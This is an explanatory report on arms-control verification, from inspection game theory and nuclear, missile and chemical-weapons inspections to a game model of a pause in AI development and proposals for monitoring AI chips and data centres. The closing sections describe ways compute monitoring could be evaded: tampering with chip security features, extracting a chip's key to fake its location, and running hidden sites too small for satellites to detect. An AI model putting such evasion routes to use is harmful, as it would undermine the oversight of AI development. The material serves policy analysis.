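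A later experiment with 200 participants (Rauhut 2015, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*) changed the inspectors' rewards instead. In theory, a larger reward should reduce theft without changing how often inspectors inspect. In the experiment, it reduced theft but also increased inspection.

These participants played for small sums and made the same choice 30 times. A government has expert staff to work out its strategy, but it may have to decide only once whether to break a treaty. The experiments give some reason to expect heavier penalties to deter violations, but they are weak evidence about how much.

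### How many sites to visit

Inspectors also have to decide how many places to check. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and has falsified its declaration for 5 of them. Inspectors choose 18 sites at random and always recognise a false declaration when they visit. The probability that they miss all five is

(82/100) × (81/99) × (80/98) × (79/97) × (78/96) ≈ 0.36.

They therefore have about a 64% chance of finding at least one, although they visit fewer than a fifth of the sites. By the deterrence formula, this is enough to deter a violation if the loss from detection is at least 0.57 times the gain.

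The probability of detection depends heavily on how many sites are false. With 18 visits, inspectors have only an 18% chance of finding a single false site, but an 88% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. If there are five, the chance is 64%, and inspectors need 37 visits to raise it to 90%. If they recognise only 80% of the false sites they visit, the 64% falls to 55%.

Inspecting a random sample of sites is a good way to find widespread cheating but a poor way to find a single violation. It may suffice if a state has to cheat at many sites to gain a military advantage, but it is a poor safeguard if one hidden site would be enough to gain it. The parties need to decide what the smallest dangerous violation would be before they choose a sample size.

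### How soon is soon enough

For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting civil material to weapons, has quantified that smallest violation. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

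The agency also has goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of such an amount:

- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been irradiated in a reactor
- three months for the same materials in irradiated form, such as the plutonium in spent fuel
- one year for materials such as low-enriched uranium

These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The match is loose for the most dangerous material. The agency estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal in seven to ten days, long before the one-month goal for detection runs out.

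Avenhaus and Krieger quote an international agreement under which inspections are meant to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". They describe two ways to model this. The first is to count every day between the start of a violation and its discovery. The second is to set a critical time and treat any later discovery as a failure, which better describes a breakout that nobody can undo once it is complete.

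When a violation must be found within a critical time, the schedule of visits can matter as much as their number. Suppose a breakout takes one month and inspectors come every three months on a fixed schedule. A violator who starts the day after a visit will finish before the next one, so the chance of timely detection is zero. If the visits are equally frequent on average but come at random, the probability of at least one within a time *w* is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), where *m* is the average number of visits per month. For an average of one visit every three months, the probability is 28% for a one-month breakout, 63% for three months and 98% for a year. Inspectors can therefore improve their chances by visiting more often, and negotiators can improve them by making a breakout take longer.

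### A year's warning from Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers relied heavily on slowing a breakout. American negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits, up from the two to three months they estimated before the deal.

The deal's limits followed from this aim. Producing weapon-grade uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, supplied a little less than one unit a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of the roughly 19,000 it had installed. Starting from natural uranium, these machines would have needed somewhat more than a year to produce that amount.

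Iran could have saved time by starting with uranium it had already enriched. The deal therefore limited its stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to no more than 3.67%.

The year was meant to give inspectors time to notice a breakout and other governments time to respond, by restoring sanctions under the deal's own procedure or by some stronger measure. The calculation covered only the time needed to produce material at known plants. Building a usable weapon would have taken Iran longer, and a secret enrichment plant would have made the calculation useless.

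The one-year breakout time was also temporary. The main limit on centrifuges was due to last ten years and the limit on the stockpile fifteen. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that the breakout time could shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year. Iran could have complied throughout and still come closer to a bomb as the limits expired.

### A pause in AI that gets harder to police

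In a pause on AI development, the response window could shrink even if none of the limits expired. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how long two rival states could sustain such a pause. In the scenario, one state is six months ahead of the other. Both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research, and either might secretly resume the research it stopped.

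Gan compares what each state expects from four outcomes:

- *C*, for cooperation, is its payoff when both states pause.
- *T* is its payoff from a secret breakout that the other side does not answer in time.
- *R* is its payoff when both states race.
- *S* is its payoff from waiting while the other side advances.

He assumes that *T* > *C* > *R* > *S*. Without monitoring, the states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and each has an incentive to defect even if it has evidence that the other intends to cooperate.

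In his example, each state values survival at 1 and full control of the future at another 4. The states share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. An unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the state that breaks out. The state that keeps pausing gets 0.6, less than the 1.0 from racing, so if it discovers the breakout it prefers to restart its own programme.

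If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, it catches a breakout within the response window *w* with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A cheat that is caught in time gets *R*, and one that is not gets *T*. Compliance is worth at least as much as this gamble when

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

With Gan's figures, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so monitoring must produce 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032, findings a month. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, but would have a 32% chance of finding it within the first 12. The simple formula gives the same 32% threshold. The gain from cheating is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and the loss from being caught is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so the threshold is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5).

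The states will also accept only so much monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will reject verification that reduces its payoff by more than that. Gan sets the reduction at 27 for each unit of *m*, so neither state will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring within that limit can deter violations only if the response window is at least 0.383 / (1.5 / 27), or about 6.89 months.

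### Why the window shrinks

Gan allows 12 months for a follower to close a six-month gap. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As the gap closes, it has fewer methods left to pick up, until it must rely only on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, catching up takes twice as long as the lead when learning from the leader is initially about four times as fast as the follower's own research.

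The two states' stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, it doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which the states could do research doubles every year. A state that breaks out later therefore has more chips and takes less time to reach the leader's frozen position.

| Start of secret breakout | Months to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
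|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pause | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| Month 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required chance of detection stays at 32%, but the time available to achieve it keeps shrinking. After month 18.9, paying for enough monitoring would leave the states worse off than a race, which is worth 1.0. Both would then refuse to pay, although neither has cheated and the visible gap between them is the same as on the first day. This resembles the future loss of power in the last section, but here the power grows out of sight, in chips that a state has not yet used for the forbidden work.

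A fixed deadline for detection can become useless in the same way. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met a one-year deadline, but the follower had already overtaken the leader 8.61 months after breaking out.

### What would make a pause last longer

In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation affordable through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which a secret programme could not catch up before the scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, the agreement fails from the start. A slow response also shortens cooperation, which lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

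The agreement can also require both sides to do the same safety research and verify that they do it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applying that reduction to the assumed 10% risk under cooperation lowers it to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth about 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and gives each state more to spend on monitoring. The states can then manage with a response window of 5.44 months, and the pause can last until month 25.5. Verifying the safety research may add to the cost of monitoring, but the benefit remains unless it adds more than 27%.

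Rivals of similar strength have less time before the follower catches up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind but relying on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement with it can never start at the original monitoring cost, but it can at half that cost, because the states then need a window of only 3.45 months. Methods of observing AI chips and data centres therefore matter most in a close contest, where poor methods might rule out any agreement.

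### How far to rely on the dates

The date when cooperation fails, month 18.9, depends on the numbers Gan put in and is not a forecast. Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost and the game's catastrophe risks as illustrations. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dependable part of the argument is that growing computing power shortens the window during a pause.

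The result depends heavily on some of those numbers. The development scenario behind Gan's model carries much higher risks than the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then last until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the states have much less to gain by cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

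Gan also assumes the follower wins its prize once it passes the leader's frozen position. But in his simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced level first. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating than Gan supposes. For the leader's breakout, he assumes a fixed response window of 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may fail at month 12.4.

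In the model, monitoring never raises a false alarm, and every finding is public. Even with enough monitoring, racing remains a stable outcome, because a state that expects its rival to race will race as well. Neither state can attack the other. If one breaks out, the other can only restart its own programme.

### Enough to deter, too little to reassure

Monitoring at Gan's deterrence threshold fails to detect 68% of breakouts in time. It works because a calculating government with the assumed payoffs has no reason to attempt one. It offers little protection against a government that values control more than its rival supposes, or that thinks it can evade the inspectors.

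To keep the chance of a successful breakout at or below 10% at the start of the pause, the states would need ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19, findings a month. This is six times the deterrence threshold and more than three times the most either state would accept, which is 0.056 findings a month. At that lower rate, monitoring would catch only about 49% of breakouts within 12 months.

The chance of detecting a breakout also matters to a rival considering a first strike. In the earlier example of a suspicious state, attacking was the better choice when the probability of a breakout exceeded about 0.167. If that state starts with a suspicion of 0.30, a clean report from monitors who catch 32% of breakouts lowers it only to about 0.23, and the state still attacks. A clean report from monitors who catch 90% lowers it to about 0.04, and the state no longer attacks. Monitors who catch 32% of breakouts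 could be enough to deter a calculating state from breaking out and still leave its rival afraid enough to strike.

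## What arms inspectors can see, and what inspection gives away

The detection rates in the last section were assumptions. In practice, actual rates depend on what a treaty lets inspectors look at. Host countries bargain hard over this access because inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty.

### A watch at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Both sides had to destroy them within three years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Each side declared its missiles and where it kept them, and the other side's inspectors checked the lists and watched the destruction.

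New production was harder to rule out. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the negotiators dealt with this. Up to 30 American inspectors could live at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 m long and the SS-25's was 3.07 m, so the scanner had to detect a difference of 20 cm. The inspectors could also pick a missile eight times a year, have its canister opened and look inside.

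The scanner, CargoScan, arrived late. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in the Moscow Times, attributes the delay to the scanner's technical complexity and long haggling over details. It adds that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace. Site commanders referred their disputes to a joint commission in Geneva. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an agreement in December 1989 settled the equipment and procedures.

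Without a scanner, inspectors had to rely more on opening canisters. If the plant shipped 50 canisters in a year and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 16% chance of finding it. If five held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 60%, which matters more because a rebuilt force was a greater danger than a single missile.

Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

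The gate inspectors learned nothing about activity inside the plant or production anywhere else. Their inspection rights also ended before the ban did. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reported that the Russians were due to leave Magna that May, while an American team would stay at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. The INF Treaty remained in force for another 18 years without inspections before the United States withdrew.

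### Satellites, and the promise to leave them alone

The 1972 SALT I agreements, which set the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles, provided for no inspectors. Each side relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other equipment that a state uses to watch from outside. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things in ways that impeded verification. But neither had to change its normal building practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep it.

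Later treaties repeated the promise, and the INF Treaty added to it. For up to three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union six times a year to open the roofs over its SS-25 launchers at a chosen base and display the missiles for satellites to photograph. The protection lasts only as long as the treaty that contains it. Even with that protection, satellites can count missile silos but cannot see how many warheads each missile carries.

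### Counting warheads at short notice

New START, an American-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, including those not deployed. Twice a year, each side declared how many of each it had and where they were based, and inspectors checked those numbers. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved one between sites.

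Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. The inspectors named the base after arriving in the country. At a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check. The host removed the nose cone and showed the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test this with a radiation detector.

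If one side had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten inspections, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles.

The treaty left a lot unseen. It did not limit stored warheads or short-range nuclear weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many the bomber could carry. It also did not require either side to reveal where its submarines were at sea. That secrecy helped both sides, because a submarine the enemy cannot find can retaliate after a surprise attack. The inspectors could check the size of the force without making it easier to destroy.

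Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits. American satellites could still watch the silos, but American inspectors could not look under the missiles' nose cones. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of a five-year extension that CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes as unconditional.

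### Seals, cameras and dust

The IAEA works more like an auditor. A state under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors compare each plant's accounts with their own measurements. They also seal containers and leave cameras running, so that on the next visit they can check for broken seals and unexplained movements instead of measuring everything again. How often they visit depends largely on the agency's timeliness goals.

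Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can tell from tiny particles how highly enriched the uranium is. In 2003, such samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the particles came from second-hand imported equipment, and the agency later found that much of the evidence supported this. The samples alone could not establish that Iran had enriched the uranium itself.

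Auditing declared sites does little to reveal undeclared ones. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret bomb programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states also declare activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture. It lets inspectors visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. Inspectors still need some idea of where to look, and work on a bomb's design that uses no nuclear material may leave no particles for them to find.

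### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Members declare any stocks and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them routinely. To check anything else, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the OPCW's Executive Council 12 hours to block an abusive request by a three-quarters majority.

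The rules for such a visit appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The team may not include citizens of either the accusing or the accused state, though the accuser can propose an observer. The main deadlines are:

- The host learns which site the team will inspect at least 12 hours before the team lands.
- Within 12 hours of the landing, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
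- Within 36 hours, it must bring the team to the edge of the site.
- Within 108 hours, it must let the team in.

A host that uses all the time allowed therefore has at least five days after learning of the visit before it must let inspectors in, and at least a day before anyone has to record traffic leaving the site. Even once recording starts, the team cannot search people or personal cars as they leave. The host could remove documents or a flask that way, but not a production line. While the team waits, it can take air, soil and wipe samples around the perimeter.

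As of July 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had instead asked for improvised missions in places including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Preparations for challenge inspections were also incomplete, as 51 of the 193 members had not said where inspectors should enter their country. States do use a milder procedure, the request for clarification. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to one that France and others made jointly in March 2026 under the same article of the treaty.

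Syria suggests that an unused right to inspect doesn't mean the threat alone deters cheating. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and in OPCW (2025) the organisation's head said there was no doubt that the former Syrian authorities had continuously tried to mislead it about the extent of their programme. In June 2026 the new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the original declaration, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). No member had demanded a challenge inspection, despite years of doubt about that declaration.

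*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. The strikes came seven days after the attack, and a prompt request might have brought inspectors to a suspect site about as quickly. A few governments friendly to Syria on the convention's Executive Council could not have blocked it. Syria might still have refused to let the team in, and the request could not have punished the Douma attack. But it would have tested whether the suspect sites were in use before anyone destroyed them.

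### Openness that helps an attacker

All these treaties restrict what inspectors may see, and the restrictions make cheating easier to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states have a good reason to insist on these restrictions, because access that reassures a rival may also show it how to win a war. They think this explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone.

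In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other wants to check. The first can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, in which case the second must rely on its spies and satellites. An agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement.

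For example, suppose A and B split something worth 1 equally, and B might build a forbidden weapon. War would reduce A's payoff by 0.1. B will comply only if A would catch at least 60% of violations, and A's satellites alone would catch only 30%. Inspectors at B's military bases raise that to 70%, but what they learn also raises A's chance of winning a war from 0.50 to 0.55. War is then worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to A, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from sharing, so the agreement holds.

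Suppose that the same bases also contain B's air-defence headquarters, and that the visits raise A's chance of winning to 0.65. War is then worth 0.55 to A, so A will attack unless it gets at least that much. B could offer 0.55 and keep 0.45. But if B expects 0.48 from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, the two sides together want 1.03 when only 1 is available, and no division will satisfy both. Keeping inspectors outside the gates might be safe for B, but if they then catch only 40% of violations, they will not deter B from cheating, so no level of access works.

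Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing useful in war, some level of it would always support an agreement, however tempting the weapon. Even if A could respond only slowly to a breakout, perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off than having no agreement, and both sides would save the cost of arming. This assumes that monitoring costs nothing. Gan instead assumes, in the AI model described earlier, that monitoring uses up resources but gives away no secrets. If it gave away secrets too, the two states would accept less of it, and the pause would probably fail sooner.

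How much inspection gives away depends on the weapon and on what surrounds it. Plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring a country's military bases. Assembling the material into bombs is a small job that a state could do at many bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need much more intrusive visits to monitor a ban on it. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

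### How well the history fits

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without any inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could call up trained men quickly, so inspectors would have had to look much more closely. Inspectors had managed this in Germany after the First World War, under terms the victors imposed, which suggests that the method could work.

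Inspection can expose a state's weakness to its friends as well as its rivals. Britain refused to be inspected after the Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned that inspections might reveal how low its stocks of war material had become. The concern was partly about Germany, but ministers also feared that France, which relied on a British promise to defend it, would stop believing the promise if it saw the depleted stores.

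Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites had improved. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to watch because their launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have got near stealth technology and other secrets. A later American proposal, which led to the gate at Votkinsk, limited continuous monitoring to one plant and used a sensor that could recognise banned missiles without recording details of the others.

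This history supports the theory, but Coe and Vaynman have to infer how dangerous inspection seemed from what officials wrote and said, and officials could change their minds for political reasons. Under Gorbachev, Soviet leaders became more willing to accept inspectors, partly because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military strength. Jervis would credit this change more to the new politics than to the new inspection scheme. In her later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible.

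The arms races in these cases, including Iraq's, account for almost 40% of world arming over the past two centuries. We can't tell from that figure how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

### Spying through the inspectors

The clearest case of inspection giving an enemy useful information comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. At the time, the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

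Saddam had reason to fear the inspectors even if not every report was true. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting him personally. To find out whether the concealment had stopped, inspectors had to question people who knew how he was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could also show where he lived and how his guards worked. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime.

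Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspections increased suspicion when they should have reduced it, and this contributed to the American invasion of 2003.

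Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if it had been safe, and that this would have prevented the war. The second conclusion is doubtful. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it would have had to stay open to inspection permanently, and an American government that wanted to remove Saddam might still not have been satisfied. Coe and Vaynman point out that American investigators settled the question after the invasion at modest cost, but those investigators had the support of an occupying army and no longer needed the regime's permission.

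Iran has made related accusations since June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iranian officials claim that the IAEA passed confidential information to Israel, and that a critical report by the agency gave the attackers a pretext. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has denied that the report could justify military action. The accusations come from the Iranian government, not from an independent inquiry. On 12 June 2025, the agency's governing board formally found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but this finding neither confirms nor disproves the alleged leak.

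Iran has also complained to the OPCW. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran world's biggest victim of chemical weapons*, an Iranian deputy foreign minister says that American and Israeli attacks damaged several declared chemical sites that OPCW inspectors had been visiting. Even if they did, this wouldn't show that the attackers used the inspectors' information, because satellites, spies or Iran's own public statements could have led them to the same buildings. Still, a government may refuse to admit inspectors even without proof that earlier ones leaked information.

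### Ways of showing less

One remedy is managed access, which lets the host protect secrets during a visit. Under the challenge inspection rules, the host can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances, so that a sample doesn't reveal a company's recipe. In a large complex, it can let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of showing them every building. If it refuses full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is happening there, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

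No state has requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how managed access works in one comes from exercises. In May 2025, 13 OPCW inspectors practised such scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical agents. An exercise can test whether inspectors find what they need with half the equipment covered, but not how a government with something to hide would behave.

Nuclear warheads need stronger protection, because a detailed radiation reading can reveal how a bomb works. With an information barrier, a computer in a sealed box analyses the reading and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The yes-or-no question it answers has to be fixed in advance. If inspectors could keep changing the question, asking whether an object held more than 2 kg of plutonium, then 3 kg, then 2.5 kg, ten answers could narrow the amount to about a thousandth of the original range.

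In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian officials. It measured a real plutonium weapon component in a sealed container and displayed only whether it passed six tests, including whether the plutonium was weapon-grade. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together and tried out inspections in which Norway played the nuclear-armed state. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium, because Norway could not legally handle weapon parts.

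Each side also has to trust the box. The host worries that it might secretly store the reading, and the inspector worries that it might show green for any object. One answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Another is to avoid recording the secret at all. Physicists at Princeton tested a method for this on metal cubes, not warheads. The host secretly gives each detector a starting count before the measurement. If the object matches a trusted reference, the radiation brings every detector to the same total, which reveals nothing about the design. With a substitute, the totals vary in a visible pattern.

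These trials show that inspectors can get a yes-or-no answer about an object without learning its design. They are weaker evidence that the answer would satisfy a suspicious government. Inspectors need a trusted reference for comparison, and even if the objects they test pass, the host may have others it never declared.

### Location

A cover or a sealed box can hide an object's details, but the inspector still has to go to where the object is. Even if every instrument gives only a yes or a no, the inspector sees the route, the guards, the entrances and the rooms the host wanted to protect. Inspectors from neutral countries reduce this risk only if they keep what they saw to themselves. UNSCOM was an international body, and information from its inspections still reached national intelligence agencies.

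How much an inspection gives away depends on what the rival already knows. Missile silos and large enrichment plants are visible in satellite images, so a visit adds details such as the layout of an underground hall, which might help an attacker choose where to aim. Inspecting a secret command post gives away much more, because it could reveal the post's location and make it a target.

When weapons survive by moving, inspecting them before they leave base can limit what the inspection gives away. New START's inspectors counted warheads on submarine missiles in port and on mobile missiles at their bases. The submarines and mobile launchers could then leave, and the inspectors had no right to follow them.

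## Monitoring AI development: chips, data centres and workloads

An AI agreement would give inspectors less to look at than a missile treaty does. A training run leaves no radioactive particles and its product is a file, so inspectors would mostly have to track the hardware. If two states agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation, each would need to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are used for.

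In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The proposal covers only large projects, which use thousands of chips for months. It has six layers, and Baker and colleagues think each could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully.

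| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | How it could miss a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records that chips keep of their own activity | Which programs, data and models ran | The owner or a supplier tampers with the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Some traffic bypasses the tap or carries a hidden message |
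| Analogue sensors | Physical readings, such as power use | Whether the declared work explains the readings | Hidden work resembles declared work |
| Whistleblowers | Private reports from staff | Leads on any kind of violation | Few people know, and they stay loyal |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Contradictions and new leads | Staff lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted messages | Leads on any kind of violation | Secrecy holds, or other states doubt the evidence |

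If each layer missed 30% of violations, and the misses were independent, all six together would miss only 0.07%. But taps and sensors monitor only the equipment inspectors attach them to. At a hidden site where the owner has also disabled the chips' security features, only the last three layers work, and together they would miss 2.7%.

### Counting chips from the factory

New chips come from very few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors then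 count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none leave. The resulting register of chips and locations would miss any chips that smugglers diverted on the way.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A search for one enormous building might miss such a run, but its chips would still have come from a factory.

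Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. In a separate search for large sites, Epoch AI identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total.

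Governments could count chips more accurately than a research group working from public sources, because they can demand sales and customs records. But a register that missed just 1% of the world's chips would still overlook about 200,000. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the overlooked chips would be enough for at least two such runs at once.

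Future chips could also report where they are. A chip would answer signals from several servers, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from each one, because no signal travels faster than light. An answer within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer from the declared address while the chip was used elsewhere.

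### Looking for hidden data centres

Inspectors searching for an undeclared data centre can start with building permits, electricity supplies, chip sales and satellite images. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment best distinguishes it from other large buildings. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that infrared cameras can also detect the heat. The search produces a list of suspect buildings, which inspectors or intelligence agencies then have to check.

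Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

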